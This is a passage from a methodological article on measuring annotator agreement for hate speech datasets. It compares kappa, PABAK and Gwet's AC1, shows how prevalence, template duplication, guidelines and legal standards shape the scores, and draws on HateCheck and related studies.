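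HateCheck's interval is much narrower because the dataset is larger. If all 3,901 cases were independent, the disagreement estimated in the previous section would imply a range of about 0.92 to 0.94. But most cases come from templates, so they aren't independent. If every version of a template drew the same labels, the interval would widen to about 0.91 to 0.95, still far above the usual thresholds. These intervals only account for the choice of texts, so they don't show how a different group of ten annotators would have labeled the cases.

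### Gwet's way of naming a score

Gwet objects that people look up a score on these scales as if it were exact. In the AgreeStat chapter he considers a coefficient of 0.50, which Landis and Koch would call "moderate". That label may be acceptable with 25 subjects, three raters and four categories. With ten subjects, two raters and two categories, the score isn't significantly different from zero, and Gwet thinks the only defensible label is "poor". He means that so small a study can't rule out poor agreement. The raters may agree very well, and a larger study could show it.

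His alternative keeps the existing scales but uses the standard error to choose the label. The researcher calculates the probability that the true coefficient lies in each band, then adds these probabilities from the top band down until the total passes 95%. The band that takes the total past 95% gives the label.

The ten comments have a kappa of 0.72 with a standard error of about 0.15. The probability that the true value is above 0.8 is therefore about 27%, above 0.6 about 77%, and above 0.4 about 98%. Only the last passes the 95% threshold, so Gwet's method labels the agreement "moderate", while direct lookup labels it "substantial". For HateCheck the two methods give the same label.

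### From 0.982 to 0.16

Published scores for hate speech labels cover almost the whole positive range. *A Dataset of Hindi-English Code-Mixed Social Media Text for Hate Speech Detection* (Bohra, Vijay and colleagues, 2018) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.982. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 for its own dataset and describes that figure as comparable to earlier work.

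Bohra and colleagues' high kappa doesn't prove that they have the best labels. Two annotators with a background in linguistics received the same 50 tweets as reference examples, then labelled 4,575 tweets as hate speech or normal speech. They must have disagreed on only about 38. Bohra and colleagues had collected the tweets by searching for hashtags and keywords from politics, protests and riots. One tweet they present as hate speech reads, in translation, "I hate my manager, I want to kill that guy." Under HateCheck's definition this is not hate speech, because the writer isn't attacking the manager for belonging to a protected group. Two teams could each reach a kappa above 0.9 while giving that tweet opposite labels.

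Recent projects mostly report lower figures, and they measure different things:

- *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for a choice between hate, offensive and neutral. The score ranges from 0.36 to 0.65 across languages.
- *Explain the Flag* (2026) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 for English and 0.74 for French. Annotators could answer "unsure", which counts as halfway between yes and no.
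- *AfriHate* (2025), which covers 15 African languages, gives a Randolph's kappa between 0.46 and 0.81 and describes this as medium to high agreement.

Ranking these numbers would mean comparing three different coefficients, from annotators who had different categories, languages and instructions. Even within one dataset, the score depends on the question. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a survey of hate speech datasets, reports that Fleiss' kappa in the ETHOS dataset was 0.814 for whether a comment was hateful and 0.977 for whether the hatred concerned disability.

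Datasets with the same raw agreement can have different scores. The same survey describes a dataset of posts from the social network Parler, on which 112 students reached 72% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. The 2021 dataset with the Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 also had 72% raw agreement. Those two projects used different coefficients and label categories, but *HateModerate* (2023) shows a similar gap with both held constant. Its annotators checked whether example texts matched the guidelines of a content moderation policy. They agreed on 89.6% of the hateful examples and 91.2% of the non-hateful ones, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52 for the first group and 0.81 for the second. Calculated from these figures, chance agreement was about 78% for the hateful examples and 54% for the others, because the annotators' answers were much more lopsided for the hateful examples.

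## How the choice of texts moves the score

Fleiss' kappa measures how much a group of annotators agree on a particular set of texts. If the same people label a different set with the same care, their kappa can be much higher or lower. The most predictable cause of this difference is prevalence, the share of texts that are hateful.

### One mistake in 67 texts

Suppose every text has a correct label, and each annotator independently gets it wrong 1.5% of the time, whether or not the text is hateful. This error rate roughly fits HateCheck, where pairs of annotators agreed about 97% of the time.

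Two of these annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.985² + 0.015² = 0.970. This probability does not depend on how many of the texts are hateful.

Chance agreement does change with the share of hateful texts. If 68.2% of the texts are hateful, as in HateCheck, the annotators call 0.682 × 0.985 + 0.318 × 0.015 = 67.7% of texts hateful. Chance agreement is 0.677² + 0.323² = 0.562, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562) = 0.93. The table repeats the calculation for collections with less hate speech.

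| Prevalence | Share labelled hateful | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.2% | 67.7% | 0.970 | 0.562 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 0.970 | 0.881 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.39 |

On Landis and Koch's scale, the same people with the same error rate go from "almost perfect" to "substantial" to "fair".

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a general formula for two raters. If both raters label any text correctly with probability a, and the prevalence is p, it reduces to:

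kappa = (2a − 1)² p(1 − p) / [(2a − 1)² p(1 − p) + a(1 − a)]

Kappa is the share of the total variation in the labels that comes from real differences between texts. The term with p(1 − p) measures this variation, which is largest when half the texts are hateful and shrinks towards zero as the share of hateful texts approaches 0% or 100%. The term a(1 − a) is the variation that comes from mistakes, and it stays the same whatever the texts are.

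Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, a prevalence of 1%. An annotator finds 98 or 99 of them but also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,900 others, or about 148 posts, so three in five of this annotator's "hateful" labels are wrong. A second annotator makes about as many mistakes, mostly on different posts.

These annotators would have to cut their errors to about one in 280 texts to reach a kappa of 0.93 on a collection with 5% hate speech, and to about one in 1,300 on a collection with 1%.

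The kappa of 0.39 depends heavily on the assumption that annotators make mistakes equally often on hateful and non-hateful texts. Most ordinary posts are about things like football or breakfast, and few people would call 1.5% of them hateful. If annotators still miss 1.5% of hateful posts but wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest, kappa at a prevalence of 1% is 0.89, because when hate is rare, kappa depends mainly on how often annotators flag harmless posts. So 0.39 does not predict how HateCheck's annotators would do on a random sample of tweets.

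Researchers partly decide the prevalence of hate speech when they collect texts. In the datasets from Davidson and colleagues (2017) and Founta and colleagues (2018), 5% to 6% of tweets are hateful. According to the appendix to HateCheck, Davidson's team searched Twitter for keywords from an online list of hateful terms and then sampled from the accounts that had used them. Founta's team began with random tweets, then added ones with negative sentiment and offensive words. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across eight languages, in random samples from a single day in 2022. A team that searches for slurs instead of sampling at random can raise its kappa without improving its instructions or its annotators.

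Medical researchers have the same problem with rare diseases. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (1988) concludes that kappa is not a general measure of how reproducible a diagnosis is, and that researchers shouldn't report it alone.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, drew attention to what statisticians call the kappa paradox, in which raters almost always agree and still get a low score. In an extreme example from Gwet, two raters judge whether 125 people have some trait. Both say yes for 118 people, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but chance agreement is 94.6%, so the kappa is −0.03.

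Gwet considers this result wrong because he would expect raters like these to be highly reliable. Artstein and Poesio disagree. Suppose 95% of texts belong to one category, and two annotators assign labels at random in those proportions. They will agree on 90.5% of texts, and on at least 85.7% they will both choose the correct label. When one category is this common, high agreement and high accuracy don't show that annotators can tell the categories apart. They also need to agree on the rare category, and Gwet's raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait.

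Artstein and Poesio also show algebraically that kappa is close to the agreement on the rare category alone. With two labels, their result can be written as an exact rule:

kappa = agreement on "hateful" + agreement on "non-hateful" − 1

Agreement on "hateful" is the probability that, when one annotator has called a text hateful, another annotator has too. Agreement on "non-hateful" works the same way. For the annotators who err on 1.5% of texts, the figures are:

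| Prevalence | Agreement on "hateful" | Agreement on "non-hateful" | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.2% | 98% | 95% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 77% | 98% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 40% | 98% | 0.39 |

The low kappa in the last row correctly reflects that a second annotator would confirm only two in five "hateful" labels. This matters to anyone who plans to use those labels to study hate speech or to train software to find it. The problem is hard to see in the raw agreement of 97%, which comes almost entirely from posts that neither annotator labeled hateful.

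*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, an article in a medical journal, recommends reporting agreement for the two labels separately. This seems a good rule for hate speech datasets too, because kappa combines the two figures into one, and a reader who sees only 0.75 can't tell which label had lower agreement.

### PABAK and AC1

Other statisticians have tried to remove the effect of prevalence, most simply with the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For two labels, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, which is equivalent to fixing chance agreement at 0.5, as Randolph's kappa does.

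Someone who wants to describe the annotators apart from the texts might reasonably prefer PABAK. If annotators are equally accurate on both kinds of text, their observed agreement depends only on their accuracy, and so does PABAK. For the annotators above, PABAK is 0.94 whether the prevalence is 68.2%, 5% or 1%.

The argument depends on the equal accuracy, however, and nobody can confirm that from the labels alone. PABAK also assumes that people labelling at random would use both labels equally often. Artstein and Poesio object to this because researchers can estimate the real proportions from the labels they already have. Under this assumption, guessing can also score highly. If two annotators each pick a random 1% of posts and call them hateful, they will agree on 98% of posts and their PABAK will be 0.96, which is higher than the score of the annotators who find nearly all the hate speech.

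Gwet's own solution is a coefficient called AC1. He assumes that a rater either knows the right answer or guesses by flipping a fair coin. Two raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and then they match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of one label. This estimate is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same. His reasoning is that if a trait is rare but raters report it half the time, they are probably guessing. Chance agreement is half of this estimate, or 2q(1 − q), and the rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa.

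For the 125 people in Gwet's example, AC1 is 0.94, almost equal to the raw agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) describes AC1's low sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage.

Gwet intended his estimate of random labeling for traits that are very rare or very common, and it fits badly elsewhere. HateCheck's labels divide 68 to 32, which gives an estimated probability of about 0.87 that at least one annotator in a pair labels a case by coin flip. Pairs would then disagree on about 43% of cases, but they actually disagreed on about 3%.

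Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, raise a more basic objection. If two independent raters use the labels in the same proportions, 2q(1 − q) is the probability that they disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As one label becomes more common, independent raters agree more often, so a given level of raw agreement becomes less impressive. Kappa falls accordingly, but AC1 rises.

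If two raters each say yes 90% of the time and never say no to the same case, they agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible with those proportions. Their kappa is −0.11 and their AC1 is 0.76.

| Collection | Fleiss' kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.2% hateful, 1.5% errors | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% hateful, 1.5% errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 1% hateful, 1.5% errors | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
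| Each annotator picks a random 1% | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than competing measures. Vach and Gerke reply that he measured bias against a "true" reliability defined by his own coin-flipping model, so AC1 was bound to come closest. They leave open whether AC1 might be useful as a separate measure with its own scale.

Some researchers object strongly to reading AC1 on Landis and Koch's scale, since AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa. Switching from kappa to AC1 can therefore improve a study's rating without any change in its data. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (2013), one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which moves them from "moderate" to "substantial". A hate speech dataset with an AC1 of 0.9 may have a kappa of 0.4, so a reader needs both scores to interpret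 the 0.9.

### Clear sentences and real posts

Besides prevalence, the difficulty of the texts affects the score. Suppose the same annotators label three collections, each of them half hateful, and err on 1% of clear texts and 30% of contested ones. Kappa is 0.96 in the collection where every text is clear, 0.80 where one text in five is contested, and 0.56 where half are.

Röttger and colleagues left contested kinds of text, such as humour, out of HateCheck. That is sensible for a test suite, but it removed much of the possible disagreement before annotation began. They contrast HateCheck with work by Palmer and colleagues (2020), who took test cases from social media and found substantial disagreement over the labels.

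Even in HateCheck, some sentences seem to have been harder to label than others. If five annotators each made independent mistakes on 1.5% of cases, two or more of them would be wrong on only eight or nine of the 3,901 cases. Two or more actually disagreed with the gold label on 22, though these numbers are small.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) is a useful comparison with HateCheck because it used much the same approach on real posts. Paul Röttger is an author of both studies. Trained native speakers applied Twitter's own written policy, which, like HateCheck, defines hate speech as attacks on protected groups. Three annotators labelled each of 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022 as hate, offensive or neutral. The researchers also planted known examples of hate, scams and adult content in every batch of 2,500 tweets. If an annotator missed one, the whole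 batch had to be relabelled.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall. Among the eight languages it ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish, with an average of 0.47. A separate sample of tweets from users in the United States had a kappa of 0.64, while the general English-language sample had 0.42. Both samples were mostly in English and were labeled under the same rules, but the tweets and the three annotators were different, so we can't tell which caused the gap.

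Difficulty can't explain the whole difference between 0.93 and 0.50. HateCheck offered two labels, while this study offered three, so its annotators also had to separate offensive tweets from neutral ones. Real tweets also depend on conversations that the annotators couldn't see. But the study supports the idea that clear cases raise agreement, since it reports that annotators agreed most on the more extreme forms of hate speech.

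The 0.50 also provides very little evidence about agreement on hate speech in particular. Only about three tweets in a thousand were hateful, so even if annotators had disagreed about every one of them, observed agreement would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. The score mostly reflects how consistently annotators separated offensive tweets from neutral ones. Moons and Vandervieren advise researchers to calculate kappa for each category as well as overall, which here would give a much better idea of how reliable the hate labels are.

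The same annotators also marked scams and adult content in 300,000 of the tweets. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, but the average kappa across the eight languages was 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams. When a label is rare, kappa is close to the agreement on that label, so these averages imply that when one annotator marked a tweet as adult content, another did so about seven times in ten, compared with about one time in four for scams. PABAK would be above 0.94 for both and would not show this difference.

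The authors attribute the low score for scams to their being both rare and hard to label. The low score could have undermined one of the main findings, that Twitter removed scams far more often than hate speech, so they repeated the analysis three times, counting a tweet as a scam if at least one annotator had marked it, if at least two had, and only if all three had. In every version, Twitter was still much more likely to remove scams than hate speech. This is a good way to deal with a low kappa because it tests whether the disagreement affects the conclusion.

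### Seven copies of one sentence

Kappa counts each text as separate evidence, but HateCheck's 3,901 cases come from only 866 distinct wordings, because most are copies of a template with a different group name or slur.

Copying texts doesn't change kappa by itself. If each of the ten comments from the worked example appeared seven times with the same labels, kappa would still be 0.72. But a standard formula applied to all 70 as separate comments would give a standard error of about 0.06 instead of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval would shrink to between 0.60 and 0.83, even though the copies add no information about the annotators.

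Copies also give some sentences more influence than others. "I hate [GROUP]" counts seven times in HateCheck's kappa, while a sentence without a group name or slur, such as a complaint about forgotten keys, counts once. Templates that contain a slur count even more, because HateCheck uses 18 slurs. If annotators always labelled every copy of a template alike, the 3,901 cases would provide only as much information as about 510 independent sentences. That is fewer than the 866 wordings because some wordings have many more copies than others.

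Whether annotators did label the copies alike is a question of fact, and the published counts answer part of it. Röttger and colleagues removed 173 cases in all: the 22 that failed their four-out-of-five check, and every other case from the same templates. If failures ran through whole templates, a handful of templates would account for all 22. The numbers work out differently:

- A group template makes seven cases and a slur template makes 18. The only way to get 3,495 cases from 460 templates is with 435 group templates and 25 slur templates.
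- The released suite has 421 group templates, so 14 of them went, which accounts for 98 of the 173 cases.
- The other 75 cases must be four slur templates and three single sentences. Any other combination would need more than 22 failed cases to cause the removals.

The 22 failed cases therefore came from 21 different wordings. Annotators' reactions evidently depended on the group or slur inserted into a template as well as on the rest of the sentence. This is some evidence that copies of a template were more than repeats, and that the true uncertainty is closer to the narrow interval of 0.92 to 0.94 than to the wider one of 0.91 to 0.95. It isn't conclusive, because most of the disagreement in HateCheck came from single dissenters, and one annotator could have dissented on several copies of the same sentence.

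Anyone with the released annotations can settle the matter by resampling. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws texts at random from the dataset to make many imitation datasets and looks at how much the score varies between them. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff recommends it for alpha, whose exact distribution is unknown. For HateCheck, the draw should be by wording instead of by case:

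1. Put the cases into 866 groups, one for each template and one for each single sentence.
2. Draw 866 groups at random, returning each one after it is drawn, so that some groups come up several times and others not at all.
3. Whenever a template comes up, include all its cases with all their labels.
4. Calculate Fleiss' kappa for the resulting collection.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

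Running the same procedure on individual cases gives a second interval to compare with the one from templates. If the two are about equally wide, the annotators judged copies of a template much as they would separate sentences. If the interval from templates is much wider, they largely repeated the same judgment across copies.

A simpler check is to pick one case at random from each template, add the 406 single sentences, and calculate kappa for those 866 cases. Every wording then has the same weight. However, the score can also move because the single sentences make up a much larger part of this smaller collection and many of them are non-hateful, which changes the prevalence.

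## Written rules, personal judgement and what "correct" means

Agreement also depends on what researchers ask annotators to do. A moderator applying a company's policy and a survey respondent giving an opinion may choose between the same two labels for the same tweet, but they are answering different questions. Strong agreement suggests that the moderators interpret the policy the same way, or that the respondents share an opinion.

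*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) calls the two approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, which HateCheck used, annotators apply one written view of what counts as hateful. In descriptive annotation, they give their own judgement, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. The paper criticises most datasets for not deliberately choosing either approach. Annotators got some guidance and filled the gaps with their own views, so the labels neither recorded a range of opinions nor applied one rule consistently.

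### The same 200 tweets with three sets of instructions

To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 tweets, from Davidson and colleagues' 2017 dataset, as hateful or non-hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none beyond the prompt | 73.9% | 0.20 |
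| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | same as the prescriptive group | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The gap comes from how often annotators put the less common label on the same tweets, not from how common that label was. Calculated from the published figures, its share of all labels was about 20% in the descriptive and control groups and about 17% in the prescriptive group. When one annotator in the descriptive group chose it, another annotator also chose it about 36% of the time, compared with 82% in the prescriptive group.

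The control group's results show that the detailed guidelines raised agreement. People in this group answered the question about criteria and had a definition, yet they agreed no better than the descriptive group, who gave their personal feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about, which suggests that people with little guidance fall back on their own views.

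The experiment tested one set of guidelines on 200 tweets, and other guidelines might do worse. But it is relevant to HateCheck, because Röttger and colleagues cite their own test suite as a dataset of clear cases, on which people can agree very strongly "even with minimal guidelines". If so, much of HateCheck's 0.93 may come from sentences that people would label the same way without any rule. Few readers need a definition to call "I hate [GROUP]" hateful. The real test of whether annotators followed the definition is cases where it differs from common opinion, such as "Artists are parasites to our society." Someone using personal judgement might well call that hateful, but HateCheck's rule makes it non-hateful. A separate kappa for such cases would be better evidence about the rule than the overall score.

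### Why a short definition does so little

Ross, Rist and colleagues had already found the same problem in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017). They used ten hashtags that people can use as insults to collect German tweets about refugees, posted in February and March 2016. Six annotators from the team, working in rotating pairs, labelled 541 of the tweets. They knew the definitions in the research literature, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38.

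They then surveyed 56 internet users, who each read 20 tweets. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. For each tweet, participants answered whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and showing the rule did not consistently raise it. All the tweets came from one bitter political argument, which probably kept agreement low in both groups.

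The definition did change people's answers. Participants who didn't see it called 40% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 18%. Those who saw it called 33% hate speech and wanted to ban 33%, and their two answers differed in only 18 of 500 cases. They seem to have accepted Twitter's position that hate speech should be banned, without getting a clearer idea of which tweets count as hate speech.

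Twitter's rule forbade users to "directly attack or threaten other people" because of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. A reader still has to decide what counts as an attack. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money". It generalises and may be unfair, but they thought it was not clearly hate speech.

Detailed guidelines settle in advance how annotators should label ambiguous comments. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, show a comment that objects to men who use derogatory names for their girlfriends. Three of five annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, probably because some looked at the words and others at the intention. HateCheck has a rule for this situation, which treats criticism that quotes hate speech as non-hateful. If the guidelines had included that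 rule, all five might have given the same label without changing their minds about the comment. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that no guideline can cover every such case, particularly for crowd workers without training.

### Leaving out the term "hate speech"

Another way to raise agreement is to ask easier questions. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, designed a scheme for MaNeCo, a collection of more than 2.5 million reader comments from the Times of Malta. In their view, discrimination runs along a continuum from unintended slights to calls for violence, and people differ over where on it hate speech begins. Their scheme therefore never uses the term:

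1. Is the attitude of the comment positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group? If an individual, is this because of the person's affiliation to a group, and which one?
3. How does the comment express the attitude: through a derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotype, suggestion or threat? If it makes a suggestion, does it call for violence?

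The researchers decide what counts as hate speech after the annotators have answered. In their pilot study, they counted a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority, and contained a suggestion or threat. Someone with a stricter or looser definition could apply it to the same answers without hiring annotators again.

The pilot had 24 participants, mostly academics and students, who labelled 15 comments. Twelve used the scheme, and the other twelve made a single choice between hate speech and not hate speech, using the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code. Raw agreement was 84.6% with the scheme and 76.8% without it. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 with the scheme and 0.54 without it, and a Randolph's kappa of 0.58 with the scheme and 0.48 without it.

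The paper seems to have swapped the two coefficients. With two labels, Randolph's kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one, which gives 0.69 with the scheme and 0.54 without it. The figures for Fleiss' kappa are probably 0.58 and 0.48. Agreement is still higher with the scheme, but both scores are "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, whereas the paper describes a rise from "moderate" to "substantial". On this reading, the less common label, presumably hate speech, made up about 24% of labels with the scheme and 34% without it. The scheme probably changed what people counted as hate speech as well as making their labels more consistent, but 15 comments are too few to show how much it would help elsewhere.

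Participants agreed more about a comment's attitude and target than about how it expressed that attitude. Some admitted being tempted to mark a comment as negative because they disagreed with it. So personal opinion still had some influence, even when the question was simply about the writer's attitude.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison of questions because people answered five questions about the same 300 TikTok posts from a German state election campaign. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political and 0.48 for whether it was intolerant. Careless annotators or confusing posts would presumably have lowered both scores, so most of the difference probably comes from the question.

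### Four rounds of practice in Myanmar

Annotators can also learn to agree by talking to each other. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2022), Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues recruited eight Burmese speakers to label Facebook posts in the months before Myanmar's 2020 election. The guidelines combined a United Nations definition with Facebook's list of protected characteristics. Lawyers in Yangon reviewed them and asked for a complete list of characteristics, because a few examples would leave too much to each annotator's judgement. They also wanted the guidelines to state that attacks on a politician's decisions are not hate speech.

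The annotators worked in four pairs. Each day, both members of a pair labelled the same 100 posts separately, then discussed their disagreements in a call with their trainer, an expert in Myanmar politics. After four days, average raw agreement had risen from 68.75% to 93%.

Most of that rise came from annotators using the hateful label less, which made them agree more often by chance. Nkemelu and colleagues preferred raw agreement because kappa can drop sharply when hateful posts are rare. However, their published counts for each annotator show that the hateful label fell from 36% of all labels on the first day of training to 5% on the fourth.

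| | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled by the four pairs | 400 | 400 |
| Both partners chose "hateful" | about 80 | 7 or 8 |
| Partners disagreed | 125 | about 28 |
| Raw agreement | 68.75% | 93% |
| Fleiss' kappa over all posts | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The kappas in the table are estimates from the published counts. If chance agreement is calculated separately for each pair, as in Cohen's kappa, the score rises from about 0.24 to 0.31. With either method, the improvement is far smaller than the raw percentages suggest. By the fourth round, the partners disagreed on more than three posts for every one that both called hateful.

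The share of posts labelled hate speech fell to a seventh within four days. The researchers had shuffled the posts, so the annotators had probably learned during the training to use the label more sparingly. Fewer than 4% of all the posts ended up labelled as hate speech. The annotators came to share a stricter threshold, but there is little sign that they got better at picking out the same hateful posts. The trainer joined their discussions to keep any pair from being consistently wrong together, so the threshold they learned may largely have been the trainer's.

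### Three standards of correctness

A label can be correct in at least three senses, and agreement means something different for each.

| A label is correct if it... | High agreement supports | High agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| follows a written rule | that annotators read the rule alike and can apply it consistently | whether they read it as its authors intended, and whether the rule is a good one |
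| matches the judgement of a stated population | that people like the annotators mostly share this view | whether the annotators represent that population |
| captures what the text means to the people it targets, or the harm it does them | little, unless the annotators belong to that group | whether those people would agree, and what the text does to them |

HateCheck's gold labels follow a written rule, and one advantage of this is that outsiders can read the rule and dispute it. They may well want to, because rules differ over whom they protect. HateCheck's rule protects women, but the European Union's minimum standard for criminal law covers only race, colour, religion, descent, and national or ethnic origin. Two teams could each apply one of these rules with equal consistency and give the same abuse of women opposite labels. Annotators' consistency has no bearing on whom a rule should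 protect or how much speech it should restrict, so anyone defending a rule has to argue for those choices separately.

Agreement also doesn't show that annotators follow the rule as its authors meant it. Testing that requires comparing their labels with those of someone who knows the rule well and has labelled the same texts separately.

Descriptive annotation takes the judgement of a population as its standard, so if the population is divided over a tweet, accurate labels will be divided too. Röttger and colleagues argue that kappa then measures at best how subjective the task is, not the quality of the annotators or the dataset. The low kappa of 0.20 in their descriptive group is therefore a result rather than a defect.

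This standard depends on who the annotators are and how many there are. Suppose 40% of a population find a statement offensive and 60% do not. If five people drawn at random label it, the majority will call it offensive 32% of the time, and the gold label will be the minority's view. With 101 people, this would happen only about 2% of the time, but few projects can afford that many. Röttger and colleagues mention a 2021 study that collected judgements from 641 people, but on only 15 texts. The choice of population matters too. Another 2021 study they cite covered eight countries and found that people everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful, while views on sexually explicit language varied strongly from country to country. Strong agreement within one country would not have revealed that variation.

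It is harder to tell from labels what a post means to the people it targets, or how it harms them. Some legal definitions of hate speech are based on harm, including lost self-esteem, mental and physical stress, and exclusion from society. An annotator who sees only the text can guess at these effects but can't observe them. The Yangon lawyers raised a similar difficulty, because whether a post is demeaning can depend on how its target takes it. They advised the researchers to tell annotators that some labels would be uncertain.

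The obvious remedy is to ask the people targeted. In a 2020 project, women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them, and HateCheck reports an informal check of this kind for reclaimed slurs. Agreement among people from the targeted group is good evidence of how the group reads the text, though its members can also differ.

Agreement among annotators outside the targeted group may be least useful for subtle texts. Assimakopoulos and colleagues expect many annotators to miss unintentional discrimination, such as the use of an outdated word for a minority. Annotators might therefore all label a comment harmless because none of them noticed what its targets would notice at once.

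### When the rule is a law

Law seems the most likely place to find one right answer, because legislators have written the rule and trained people apply it for a living. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for this. The researchers asked public prosecutors at a German cybercrime centre to judge whether posts were punishable under section 130 of the Criminal Code, which prohibits incitement to hatred. The posts were invented, 156 in all, because German prosecutors would have to open an investigation into every real post they considered punishable. The prosecutors agreed strongly with each other. Laypeople who received only the text of the statute agreed very little. Laypeople who answered a series of simpler questions, about the group mentioned and what the post did to it, agreed more with each other and came closer to the prosecutors'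 judgements.

Agreement was weaker on the full dataset of 1,000 posts, most of them real. Two laypeople labelled all of it, and a lawyer labelled 101 posts. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 for whether a post mentioned a relevant group, and from 0.52 to 0.69 for whether it incited hatred or violence. For whether it was punishable, which follows from the other answers, kappa was only 0.33 to 0.43. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people "agree on the facts" but not on the interpretation. The rarity of punishable posts, about 4% of the total, must also have lowered kappa.

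von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, explains why the interpretation is hard. Under the first part of section 130, an offence requires an attack, a protected target, and a manner likely to disturb the public peace. Lawyers call such terms open-textured, meaning that their boundaries are vague and depend on context. To decide whether a statement counts as an attack, a court must also weigh the dignity of the people targeted against the speaker's freedom of expression.

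One post in the same dataset calls for ethnic Germans to be wiped out and replaced. In von Cossel's analysis, this is a call for violence against a protected group, because German law protects majorities too. The post is still not punishable, because a majority doesn't face the realistic threat of exclusion that the public-peace condition requires. Zufall and colleagues left that condition out of their questions because only a few EU countries impose it. Annotators who followed those questions would probably call the post punishable, and they could agree perfectly on that label.

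Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, asked three people with legal or criminological training to apply Greek, Italian and British law to 100 English tweets. Crowd workers had already labelled all 100 as hateful in an earlier project.

| Law | Average Cohen's kappa | All three: prosecutable | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 tweets | 48 tweets |
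| Italy | 0.42 | 9 tweets | 58 tweets |
| United Kingdom | 0.43 | 8 tweets | 59 tweets |

One of the tweets read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two of the three annotators thought a call for deportation did not necessarily reflect racial motives. The third considered the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US-Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. Korre and colleagues do not think either side has to be wrong. They blame the instructions, which didn't specify whether to consider political context.

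These annotators were a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law, reading translations of laws from three countries. The German prosecutors worked with their own country's statute, so their strong agreement may come as much from shared professional practice as from the wording of the law. Korre (2025), in *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, later concluded that even the interpretation of law can be subjective, then collected 450 definitions of hate speech to compare their contents.

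Applying legal standards also greatly changes how much hate speech annotators find. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) had law students compare 488 posts with eleven definitions, drawn from Canadian criminal and human rights law and the policies of five social media platforms. The students found that only 22 posts violated any of the definitions, and marked 28 as "unclear". They judged that none of the 20 posts from one earlier dataset of implicit hate speech broke a rule, although nine had carried a hateful label. One post from that dataset asked how anyone could lend money to a person "who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues describe it as discrimination rather than hate speech.

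### Is there one true label?

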